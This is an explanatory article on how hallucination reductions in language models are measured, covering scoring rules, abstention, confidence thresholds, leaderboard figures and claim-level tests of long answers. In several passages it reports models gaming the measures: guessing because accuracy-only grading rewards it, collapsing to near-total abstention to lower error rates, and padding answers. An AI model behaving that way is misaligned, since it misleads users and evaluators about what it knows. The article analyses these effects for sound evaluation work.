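# How to tell whether a method reduces hallucination in language models: benchmark scores and evidence from inside the model

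## What counts as a hallucination, and what counts as a reduction

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. A hallucination is a plausible statement by a language model that is false or unsupported by a document the model was told to use. Researchers have proposed many methods to reduce hallucinations, from further training and search tools to direct edits of the computation inside the model, and they support these methods with two kinds of evidence. External evidence comes only from the model's outputs, and is usually a score on a test of factual questions. Internal evidence comes from the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer, or from changing those numbers and observing the effect. Researchers mean several different things by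 "this method reduces hallucination", and whether either kind of evidence justifies the claim depends a good deal on which meaning they intend.

### False about the world, or false to a document

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. These answers are false statements about the world, and people can catch them only if they know the fact or look it up.

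A model's statement can also contradict a text it was given. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary that says the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the original article says the regulator approved it in 2019. A reader needs only the article to detect this error.

The same reply can count as a hallucination when judged against the text the model was given, but not when judged against facts about the world. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and then has to say where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, which is true but contradicts the passage. Liu and colleagues argue that every test of hallucination depends on a reference for what is true,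 a limit on what the model can see of it, and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. When a paper doesn't state these, a claim like "reduces hallucinations by 40%" has no clear meaning, and a model may well get better at summarising documents faithfully while getting worse on facts about the world.

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define hallucination as output that conflicts with the model's training data or its input, rather than as false output. Suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. After the 2024 Paris games the answer is false, but under their definition it is not a hallucination, because it matches the training data. This distinction has some merit, because outdated data and invention need different fixes. But it is hard to apply, because outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's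 training data, and Bang and colleagues have to assume that the data include Wikipedia. The Tokyo answer misinforms the user whatever its cause, and it is a hallucination under the definition given at the start.

### Correct, wrong, abstained

When a factual question has a single right answer, a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or abstain by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides which of these happened. Some tests add a category for partially correct answers. For example, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 difficult questions built for the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, counts "25" as partially correct when the full answer is 24.8.

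Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and coverage is the share it attempts. Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model does not answer correctly. It measures how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it fails to give the right one.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the rest are calculated from them.

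| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (accuracy) | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Attempted (coverage) | 99% | 48% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly (hallucination rate) | 99% | 33% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 76% | 54% |

OpenAI uses "rate of hallucination" for the second row, the share of all questions answered wrongly, and by that measure the newer model hallucinates 65% less. Among the questions each model attempted, the rate of wrong answers fell only 28%. Both figures are correct, but they don't show that the newer model answers slightly fewer questions correctly, or that a rise of 51 percentage points in abstentions accounts for the whole 49-point drop in wrong answers. The comparison also doesn't isolate any one method, because OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card lists gpt-5-thinking-mini as the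 successor to o4-mini, and a great deal may change between one model and its successor.

The hallucination rate can also miss an improvement. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, answers 30 wrongly, and abstains on 30. After more training, it answers 60 correctly, answers 20 wrongly, and abstains on 20. It now gives a third fewer wrong answers, but its hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and abstentions combined, is still 50%.

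### Five ways to make fewer false statements

In that invented case the model learned new facts, which is probably what most people picture when they hear of a reduction. But a model's score may also rise only because it got better at using facts it had already stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate the two with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded, or stored somewhere in the model, if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it, worded differently and asked in both directions (for instance, where Oasis played their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but when they answered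 without reasoning first, they failed to recall 25–33%. When models could reason first, they recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model lacks a fact or has stored it but can't recall it. More training data or a larger model can supply missing facts, while recall problems require making better use of what the model already knows. The finding that storage is nearly complete applies to facts from Wikipedia, which developers have good reason to train on, and may not hold for obscure material elsewhere.

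A model can also make fewer false statements by abstaining more, with no gain in knowledge or recall. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests what models know about a wide range of entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave descriptions that matched the reference 38.8% of the time. But Llama hallucinated in 30.0% of its responses and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama abstained on about 31% of the questions and Gemma on under 3%.

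A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, as Kalai and colleagues point out, but it is useless. Training can push a real model to that point. *KARL* (2026) reports runs in which a model quickly converged to 100% abstention. Less extreme cases appear on public leaderboards. In December 2026, the third-lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 8%, belonged to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.2, answered 79% of questions correctly but was not among the three with the lowest hallucination rates. The value of abstaining depends on which questions the model gives up, so *Do I Really Know?* (2026) proposes a score that includes the share of questions a model knows and still answers.

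In longer answers, a model can reduce its errors by making fewer claims. If one answer has five false claims out of twenty and another has one out of four, both are 75% accurate, but the shorter one contains a fifth as many falsehoods. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, in its experiments, a model rewarded for avoiding errors often learned to give overly brief or uninformative replies. Counting the supported claims, as well as measuring their share, shows whether this has happened. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that one training recipe raised the share of supported claims by 23.1 percentage points while their number grew by 23%, which rules out brevity as the explanation. The share can also rise when a model pads its answers with irrelevant true claims. When the same project rewarded the share alone, it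 rose slightly more, by 24.7 points, but a judge preferred the new answers to the old ones only 43.5% of the time, apparently because some of the facts in them had little to do with the question.

Finally, an outside tool can reduce hallucinations, either by giving the model relevant text, as a search engine does, or by catching false claims before the user sees them. Liu and colleagues accept that retrieval, which means fetching documents for the model to read, substantially reduces hallucinations about facts in those documents. But even with perfect retrieval, a model may misread the text or fail to resolve a conflict between the text and what it learned in training. Retrieval also makes a new error possible, because the model can contradict the document it was given. The improvement belongs to the model and tool together, and the model's own tendency to hallucinate may not have changed.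 Jackson and colleagues exclude the tool's contribution by testing models without any tools or supplied text.

A paper that reports a reduction should therefore say which of these changes took place, because their value depends on the user. A hospital may be glad of a model that abstains on half of all questions if the answers it does give are dependable. A student who wanted the other half answered has gained nothing because, as Bang and colleagues observe, abstention prevents hallucinated content without adding knowledge. A paper can show most of these changes with little extra work by giving the counts of correct, wrong and abstained answers to the same questions before and after the method is applied, along with the number of claims in long answers and any tools used. Distinguishing the facts a model has stored from those it can recall requires a purpose-built test like that of Calderon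 and colleagues.

### Inside the model

All the measures so far leave out the model's internal computation. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists, one layer after another. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. The layers update the lists partly through attention, an operation that uses the hidden states of earlier tokens in the calculation for the current one. After the top layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, selects a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

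*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work by Mor Geva and colleagues to describe how a model typically completes the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of". In the early layers, the hidden states at the tokens of the name come to encode facts about Obama. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token of the prompt. The upper layers then extract his birthplace, and the model outputs "Honolulu".

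A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether an answer is correct, from hidden states. An intervention changes a hidden state, an attention link or a neuron (a single unit of the network) during a run to test the effect on the output.

Researchers commonly grade probes and other hallucination detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Suppose a detector scores two hallucinations at 0.9 and 0.4, and two correct answers at 0.6 and 0.1. The hallucination at 0.9 outranks both correct answers, and the one at 0.4 outranks only the answer at 0.1. Three of the four pairs of a hallucination and a correct answer are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking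 gives 1.0.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all four would leave it at 0.75. It also doesn't determine which threshold to use for flagging answers. In this example, any threshold low enough to catch both hallucinations also flags a correct answer.

### Claims about behaviour and claims about mechanism

The claim that a model now produces fewer false statements on a given set of questions is about its behaviour. This claim can be true even if the model has not gained a mechanism for distinguishing questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

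Cheang and colleagues distinguish hallucinations by whether the model relies on something it has learned about the subject. A model with no information about the obscure Brenda Johnston may answer "Portland" when asked where she was born. It may answer "Chicago" for Barack Obama because it has learned a strong link between Obama and that city, the same link that yields a correct answer about where he studied. To sort real cases, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how far the model's predictions shifted. They then trained LLaMA-3-8B to refuse questions like Johnston's while keeping its correct answers. On new questions, it refused in 82% of the cases like Johnston's, 28% of those like Obama's, and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly.

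If those rates held across all 12,293 answers in the researchers' dataset, where cases like Johnston's are by far the most common kind of error, a paper could truthfully report that the training removes roughly 73% of false statements. Yet the model refused questions it had answered correctly about as often as questions where a learned link had produced a wrong answer, so within these two groups its refusals did not separate true answers from false ones. The model seems to have learned something closer to refusing when it can recall little about the subject, which is useful on a test full of obscure names but much less useful on questions about famous people.

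Liu and colleagues note that a model with an excellent internal picture of a situation could still hallucinate by making overconfident statements from partial information, while a model with a poor picture could avoid hallucinating by abstaining. Their companion benchmark, *HalluWorld* (2026), checks what models state about artificial worlds in which every fact is on record. It tests only the beliefs that models state, and they suggest intervening on a model's internals to observe the rest.

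Graded answers are enough to support the behavioural claim, provided that the test questions resemble the ones people will ask and the report includes abstentions and lost correct answers. They can also refute a claim about mechanism, as the refusals of correct answers did here. Establishing a mechanism from graded answers is harder, because several different internal processes could produce the same answers on any given test. To establish one, researchers need evidence that the model's hidden states differ between facts it has learned and facts it has not, and that changing this difference changes whether it answers. This evidence matters most to anyone who expects a reduction to carry over to untested questions.

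## Question-answering benchmarks and how they are scored

Much of the external evidence that a method reduces hallucination comes from short-answer factuality tests. Each test has many questions, and each question has one short reference answer, such as a name, date or number. A model answers the questions, usually without a search engine, and a grader compares each reply with the reference. The test's designers choose the questions, what counts as a match and how to turn the grades into a score. The choice of scoring rule can change which of two methods looks better, even when their answers stay the same.

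### TruthfulQA and SimpleQA

In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and finance, that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One question asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. A model imitating human writing may answer that you will get arthritis, because many people have written that. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse, presumably because they had learned the misconceptions better.

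In TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues counted a reply as truthful if it made no false statement, so "I have no comment" passed. A model could score 100% without answering anything, so they also reported the share of replies that were both truthful and informative. The test covers one source of error, the repetition of popular falsehoods. It gives little evidence about what a model does when asked about an obscure fact it never learned.

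SimpleQA, which Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2024, covers that second case. Its 4,326 questions ask for facts such as who received the IEEE's Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The question writers had to find facts with a single, undisputed answer that would not change over time, and a second person had to reach the same answer independently. The writers also looked for questions that OpenAI's own models got wrong. A ChatGPT model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. On release, GPT-4o answered 38% correctly.

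The third category was the important addition because it separates a model that abstains from one that invents an answer. For a single score, Wei and colleagues took the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions that the model answered correctly. This average, called the F-score, is low if either one is low.

### How AA-Omniscience is built

Jackson and colleagues automated most of the question writing for AA-Omniscience, because writing thousands of questions by hand is slow. The original version, from November 2025, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the sciences. An AI agent drafts questions from authoritative publications and revises or discards the weak ones, and then people review the results.

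Each question must have one short, exact answer and make sense to someone who has never seen the source. The agent's first draft of one law question asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases do, so the revised question asks for the Privy Council case decided in 2020. The agent dropped a question about the date the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer is a detail of the source that is no use to a programmer. Jackson and colleagues also tested models from many laboratories on the questions and used the results to keep the set difficult.

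The test prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident and states that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. A grader model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in the original version, then classifies the reply. Jackson and colleagues chose it over three other models because its grades agreed best with human grades.

Two of these design choices, the hard questions and the prompt, limit what the scores mean. The questions were selected to be hard, so a hallucination rate of 50% here does not imply that half of a model's failures on everyday questions are false statements. Jackson and colleagues warn against applying their results to question sets of different difficulty. The prompt tells the model that giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one. Few chatbot users start with that instruction, and a model that abstains when told to may guess without it.

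The current version, 1.1, appeared in October 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or wrong. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the new set has 3,000 questions. The company keeps them private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. On a scale from −100 to 100, models score an average of 2 points lower than on the original. The company also released a new public sample, and scores on the public and private questions correlate at 0.991 across 86 models. Researchers can therefore expect a method's score on the public sample to be close to its score on the private questions, at least until models begin to train on the sample.

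### Four measures and a worked example

Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* the number of partially correct ones, *i* the number of incorrect ones, *a* the number of abstentions and *N* the total. The table applies the standard formulas to an invented test of 100 questions with no partially correct answers. The original model gets 40 right and 45 wrong, and abstains on 15. Method A changes these counts to 35, 15 and 50, and Method B changes them to 60, 32 and 8.

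| | Formula | Original | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *c* / *N* | 40% | 35% | 60% |
| Coverage | (*c* + *p* + *i*) / *N* | 85% | 50% | 92% |
| Hallucination rate | *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*) | 75% | 23% | 80% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | *i* / (*c* + *p* + *i*) | 53% | 30% | 35% |
| Net score | 100 × (*c* − *i*) / *N* | −5 | 20 | 28 |

Jackson and colleagues introduced the net score under the name Omniscience Index. It runs from −100, when every answer is wrong, to 100, when every answer is right, and is 0 when a model gives as many right answers as wrong ones.

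Method A greatly lowers the hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly. Method B raises the rate, even though it gives 13 fewer wrong answers and 20 more correct ones. The rate rises because wrong answers fall by only 29%, while questions not answered correctly fall by a third, from 60 to 40.

Under this formula, a model's hallucination rate can even rise when it answers more questions correctly. Suppose that after Method A the model replaces one abstention with a correct answer. It still gives 15 wrong answers, but now out of 64 questions not answered correctly instead of 65, so its hallucination rate rises from 23.1% to 23.4%. As long as a model makes some errors, attempting a question it would otherwise have skipped raises the rate, whether the answer is right or wrong. Optimising this rate alone would therefore favour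 a model that never answers, since its rate would be 0%.

The net score gives credit for correct answers and puts Method B ahead, 28 to 20. It also has a flaw, because a model that abstains on every question scores 0, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they first tested. They considered such a model rare in practice, since every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

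Artificial Analysis also combines these results with eight other tests in its general Intelligence Index, where accuracy has a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. If those weights apply directly to the percentages in the table, Method A scores 7.3 of the 15 available points and Method B scores 7.0, so the order reverses again. The original model, which answers 40% of the questions correctly, gets 5.25 points, only slightly more than the 5 that a model would get by always abstaining.

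### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Many tests report only accuracy, which gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues argue that this practice helps explain why hallucinations persist.

They argue that a model's first round of training, on a large body of text, produces errors because some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but they argue that it often doesn't, because developers tune their models to do well on tests that penalise abstention.

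Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. Suppose a model has a candidate answer that is correct with probability *q*. Its expected score is *q* if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so answering is better whenever *q* is above zero. A model that picks random dates for 365 unknown birthdays can expect to get one right and 364 wrong, which would still rank it above an otherwise identical model that admits it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues point to the SimpleQA results given earlier, in which o4-mini guesses far more than gpt-5-thinking-mini and has slightly higher accuracy. Its net score is much lower, at −51 compared with −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

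SimpleQA's F-score weakens this incentive without removing it. The F-score is 2*c* / (*N* + number of questions attempted). One more attempt adds 2*q* to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score whenever *q* is more than half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 0.4 gains by answering whenever it has more than a 20% chance of being right. Even a model with a nearly perfect score would gain from a guess that was slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

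The derivation shows what a model would do if its developers trained it only to maximise accuracy, but not that developers do this. The first AA-Omniscience results partly fit the argument. In November 2025, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%, even though the prompt stated that abstaining was better than a wrong answer. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% and a hallucination rate of only 48%. Its developer faced the same leaderboards, so a developer's own choices must matter as well.

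Kalai and colleagues conclude that more hallucination tests won't solve the problem, because a handful of them would have to outweigh the many prominent tests that still reward guessing. They want the builders of those prominent tests to change the scoring.

### Charging for wrong answers

They propose that the instructions for each question state a confidence threshold, *t*, and tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9.

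This penalty makes the announced threshold the best policy. If a model's answer is correct with probability *q*, its expected score from answering is

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t* / (1 − *t*).

Answering raises the average score when this is above zero. Multiplying through by 1 − *t* turns the condition into *q*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *q*)*t*. Expanding both sides and cancelling −*qt* leaves *q* > *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, an answer with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, while an answer with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

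Right-or-wrong grading is the case where *t* is 0 and wrong answers lose no points. The net score of AA-Omniscience is the case where *t* is 0.5, since a wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct answer adds. The AA-Omniscience prompt does not state this value, so the model has to infer how confident it should be before answering.

Raising the threshold to 0.75 reverses the ranking of the two invented methods. Method A scores 35 − 3 × 15 = −10, Method B scores 60 − 3 × 32 = −36, and the original model scores −95. Compared with Method A, Method B gains 25 points from 25 more correct answers but loses 51 from 17 more wrong ones. The two methods tie when the penalty for a wrong answer is 25/17 of a point, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.6. Method B is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer is only a minor nuisance, while Method A is probably better for someone who would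 act on the answer without checking it.

That comparison isn't quite fair to Method B, because it applies the penalty to answers given before the penalty was announced. A model told that it would lose 3 points for each error might withhold its least certain answers. If Method B's model withheld 20 answers, 17 of them wrong, it would have 57 right and 15 wrong, score 57 − 3 × 15 = 12, and win comfortably. Announcing the penalty is therefore as important as applying it, and a proper test would ask the questions again at each threshold. This would also show whether the model adjusts at all. Some models may give much the same answers at every threshold, and a model that assigns 90% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time will keep answering and losing points.

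The right value of *t* depends on how much an error harms the user, so no dataset can supply it. If a paper reports results at three or four thresholds instead of one, readers can choose the value that suits their use.

### Comparing methods at equal coverage

Researchers can also compare methods without setting a penalty for wrong answers, by plotting error against coverage. They first need a confidence score for every answer. They might ask the model to state a probability, use the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer, or ask the question several times and measure how often the answers agree. They then rank the answers by confidence and keep only the top ones. If they keep the top 30 of 100, coverage is 30% and error is the share of those 30 that are wrong. Repeating this with more answers, up to every question the model attempted, produces the rest of the curve. If the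 confidence scores are informative, error is low at low coverage and rises as less certain answers are included.

The table shows how this might look for the invented test. The totals match the earlier counts, but the ranking by confidence is made up.

| Most confident answers kept | Original: wrong | Method A: wrong | Method B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 (20%) | 6 (20%) | 3 (10%) |
| 50 | 16 (32%) | 15 (30%) | 8 (16%) |
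| 70 | 31 (44%) | – | 17 (24%) |
| 85 | 45 (53%) | – | 26 (31%) |

Method A does little more than a simple rule for discarding uncertain answers, which needs no training. It cuts wrong answers from 45 to 15, but the original model makes only 16 errors when it keeps just its 50 most confident answers, so Method A has moved the model along its existing curve. Method B lowers the whole curve, and at 50% coverage it makes half as many errors as the original.

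If Method B's confidence scores were instead unrelated to correctness, the 50 most confident of its 92 answers would include about 17 wrong ones, slightly more than Method A's 15. The counts of correct, wrong and abstained answers don't show how closely the scores track correctness. A paper that claims its method taught a model to recognise what it doesn't know should therefore compare the trained model with the original model plus a confidence cut-off, at the same coverage. Otherwise the reader can't tell whether the model has become better at choosing which questions to skip or just skips more of them.

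A lower curve can come from more correct answers, as with Method B's extra 20, or from confidence scores that better separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, applied to the confidence scores, measures only this separation. Two models with the same coverage may also be answering different questions, which matters if one of them reaches 50% by skipping every question about medicine. Method A's curve stops at 50 answers, so comparing the methods beyond that point would require prompting the model to give its best guess on every question.

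### The leaderboard in December 2026

A public leaderboard usually reports one accuracy and one hallucination rate for each model, which is a single point on that model's curve. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum reasoning setting had the highest accuracy and the highest net score, 67, on AA-Omniscience v1.1. The best net score in November 2025, on the original questions, was 4.8. Even allowing for the change of questions, the leading models now answer far more questions correctly.

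Two Google models had the lowest hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium reasoning setting first and Gemini 4 Argon second, both at 4% after rounding. For Carbon's high setting, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports a considerably higher rate of 11%, with an accuracy of 58%. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had hallucination rates of 50%.

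The published figures are enough to rescore three of these models at higher thresholds. The accuracies, the net scores and the two Gemini models' hallucination rates below come from Artificial Analysis. The other figures are calculated from these.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Gemini 4 Argon (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% | 58% | 48% |
| Hallucination rate | about 57% | 11% | 4% |
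| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 12% | 5% | 2% |
| Net score (error costs 1) | 67 | 54 | 46 |
| Score if an error costs 3 (*t* = 0.75) | 43 | 44 | 42 |
| Score if an error costs 9 (*t* = 0.9) | −29 | 16 | 29 |

When an error cancels one correct answer, Fable leads by 13 points. When it cancels three, the models are level to within the rounding of the published figures. When it cancels nine, the order reverses and Fable scores lower than a model that never answers. These scores again apply new penalties to existing answers, and Fable might well abstain more if the prompt asked for 90% confidence. Fable attempts about nine questions in ten and Argon about half. A curve of error rate against the share of questions answered would show whether Fable makes as few errors as Argon on the half it is most confident about, but the leaderboard has no curves.

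Fable's hallucination rate is also less certain than its accuracy. Rounding alone means it could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. The rate is based only on the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so there are fewer of them as the model improves. For Fable, there are about 630 out of 3,000. A different sample of similar questions could easily have moved the rate 4 points up or down, compared with 1.5 points for accuracy.

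### How very small models reach low rates

LFM3-1.7B, the very small model with the third-lowest hallucination rate, achieves that rate by abstaining on most questions. *Introducing LFM3* (2026), from its developer Liquid AI, reports an accuracy of 7.07% and a net score of 0.50 on the public questions. The model therefore answers about 6.6% of them wrongly, which is nearly half of those it answers in full. The remaining 86% are abstentions, perhaps with a few partially correct answers among them.

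An earlier case was more extreme. In September 2026, the lowest hallucination rate on the original version of the test was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a model by the Chinese developer OpenBMB with about a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026), it declined the vast majority of questions and had a net score of −1. The hallucination rate and net score together imply that it answered at most about 1% of the questions correctly. Jackson and colleagues had thought it rare for a model to score near 0 by hardly answering, but this one did so within months.

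At least one user misread the number. On OpenBMB's page for the model, the user asked why it was beating the best commercial systems and suggested that it was almost an ideal engine for retrieving knowledge. A reply on behalf of the developers explained that a small model can get such a result by often refusing to answer, and that people should read the rate together with accuracy and the share of questions answered.

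Abstaining on most of a hard test is still a sensible policy for a model that knows few of the answers. Artificial Analysis reports net scores between −70 and −89 for other models of similar size, which guessed. LFM3's abstentions also seem to be selective. On the same public questions, Liquid AI reports 8.75% accuracy for its previous model, LFM2.5-2.6B, which gave wrong answers to about 42%. LFM3 gives about a sixth as many wrong answers and four fifths as many correct ones. If it had skipped questions at random, its correct answers would have fallen by the same proportion as its wrong ones. But the older model might have done just as well if it had kept only its most confident 14% of answers, and Liquid AI's figures don't include that comparison.

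## Tests of long answers, conversations and answers based on documents

When people ask a chatbot for a biography, a summary of a contract or help with a program, the reply may contain dozens of statements, some true and some false. Grading the whole reply as correct or wrong isn't very informative, so researchers grade each statement separately. The score then depends on how they divide the reply into statements and whether they give credit for the amount of true information in it.

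### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

Sewon Min and colleagues popularised this approach in 2023 with FActScore, a test that asks models for biographies of people who have Wikipedia pages. Suppose a model writes that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867, won a Nobel Prize in 1903 and later taught at Oxford. A second language model splits the text into four single-fact claims about her place of birth, her year of birth, the prize and the Oxford post. A search program finds relevant passages on Wikipedia, and a grader decides whether they support each claim. The first three claims pass, but the fourth fails because Curie taught in Paris, so the biography scores 75%.

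Precision is the share of claims that are supported. A model's FActScore is its average precision over the biographies it writes, excluding requests it declines. When people checked the claims, ChatGPT scored 58%.

If the splitting model had kept Curie's place and year of birth together as one claim, the same biography would have scored two out of three, or 67%. Anyone comparing a model before and after a change should therefore split both sets of replies the same way. FActScore also counts a true claim as unsupported if Wikipedia leaves it out.

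In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the approach beyond biographies with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics. Their checker rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. For example, "She later taught at Oxford" becomes "Marie Curie later taught at Oxford". It drops claims that are irrelevant to the question and checks the rest using Google searches. The interpretability company Goodfire later used an expanded set of prompts, LongFact++, in a training study.

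### Why precision rewards saying less

A model can raise its precision by leaving out uncertain claims. For example, one reply to a request might make 10 claims, 9 of them true, while another makes 60, 45 of them true. The short reply has higher precision, 90% against 75%, but the long one contains five times as many true claims.

Wei and colleagues dealt with this by choosing a number, *K*, of true claims that a reader would want. If a reply has *T* true claims and *F* false ones, its precision is *T* / (*T* + *F*) and its recall is *T* / *K*, capped at 1. Their score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. When *T* is at most *K*, this simplifies to 2*T* / (*T* + *F* + *K*). The table uses *K* = 64, one of the values they chose.

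| | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 9 | 45 |
| False claims | 1 | 15 |
| Precision | 90% | 75% |
| Recall, with *K* = 64 | 14% | 70% |
| F1@64 | 24% | 73% |
| True claims minus false claims | 8 | 30 |
| True claims minus 3 × false claims | 6 | 0 |

The long reply now scores much higher, but the result depends on *K*. For someone who wants only ten facts, the short reply scores 90% and the long one 86%. The replies tie when *K* is 11, and the long one scores higher at any larger value.

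F1@K has the same form as SimpleQA's F-score, so it also rewards a guess whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current score. The long reply would gain from another claim with only a 40% chance of being true, and the short one from a claim with a 15% chance. Training a model to maximise F1@64 would reward it for padding its answers with guesses until they contained 64 true claims.

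The last two rows of the table subtract a penalty for each false claim, as the net score does for short questions. The long reply scores higher if a false claim cancels one true claim and lower if it cancels three. The scores are equal when a false claim cancels about 2.6 true claims. Readers can apply their own penalty if a paper gives the average number of true and false claims per reply.

### HalluHard

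FActScore and LongFact grade one reply to one prompt. In a conversation, the user asks follow-up questions, and the model's input includes its own earlier replies. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests this setting with 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Another language model plays the user and writes a follow-up question after each of the first two replies, so each conversation has three replies.

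In the first three subjects, the model has to cite a source for its factual claims. Fan and colleagues pick five claims at random from each reply and check each one in two steps. They first search the web to see whether the cited source exists and whether the model described it correctly. They then fetch the full text, including PDFs, and check whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either step counts as a hallucination.

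The *HalluHard* website illustrates the second step with a model's claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The model cites the real SimpleQA paper, but the claim fails because the paper requires answers that do not change over time. Checking only that the paper exists would not have caught the error.

The hallucination rate in HalluHard is the share of sampled claims that fail, which differs from the AA-Omniscience definition. A correct medical recommendation fails if the model attributes it to the wrong guideline, so a rate of 60% does not mean that 60% of the claims are false. For coding, Fan and colleagues check whole replies, and a reply fails if it contains any invented package, import or function call.

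Fan and colleagues published results for 17 model configurations in February 2026. Developers have since released several generations of models, but the effect of web search is still informative. Each figure below is the percentage of claims that failed, except in the coding column, where it is the percentage of replies that failed.

| | Legal cases | Research papers | Medical guidelines | Coding | Average |
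|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same, with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Without search, a model has to recall both the fact and a published source for it, which helps explain why even the best configuration failed on more than half the test. The worst, GPT-5-nano, had an average failure rate of 85.1%. Search helped a great deal with research papers and medical guidelines, but failure rates rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and Opus on coding. These rises may be due to chance. In every subject but coding, the researchers graded only 100 conversations per model. Claims from the same conversation tend to fail together, so up to 1,500 claims provide less information than the same number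 of independent claims would.

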